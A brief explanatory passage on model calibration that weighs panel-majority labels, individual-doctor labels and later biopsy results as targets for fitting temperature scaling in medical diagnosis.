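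The right labels for fitting the temperature depend on what the user wants to predict. Majority labels work for predicting a panel's verdict, while individual labels are better for predicting whether another doctor would agree with the diagnosis. When a biopsy later settles the diagnosis, its result is a better target than any vote.
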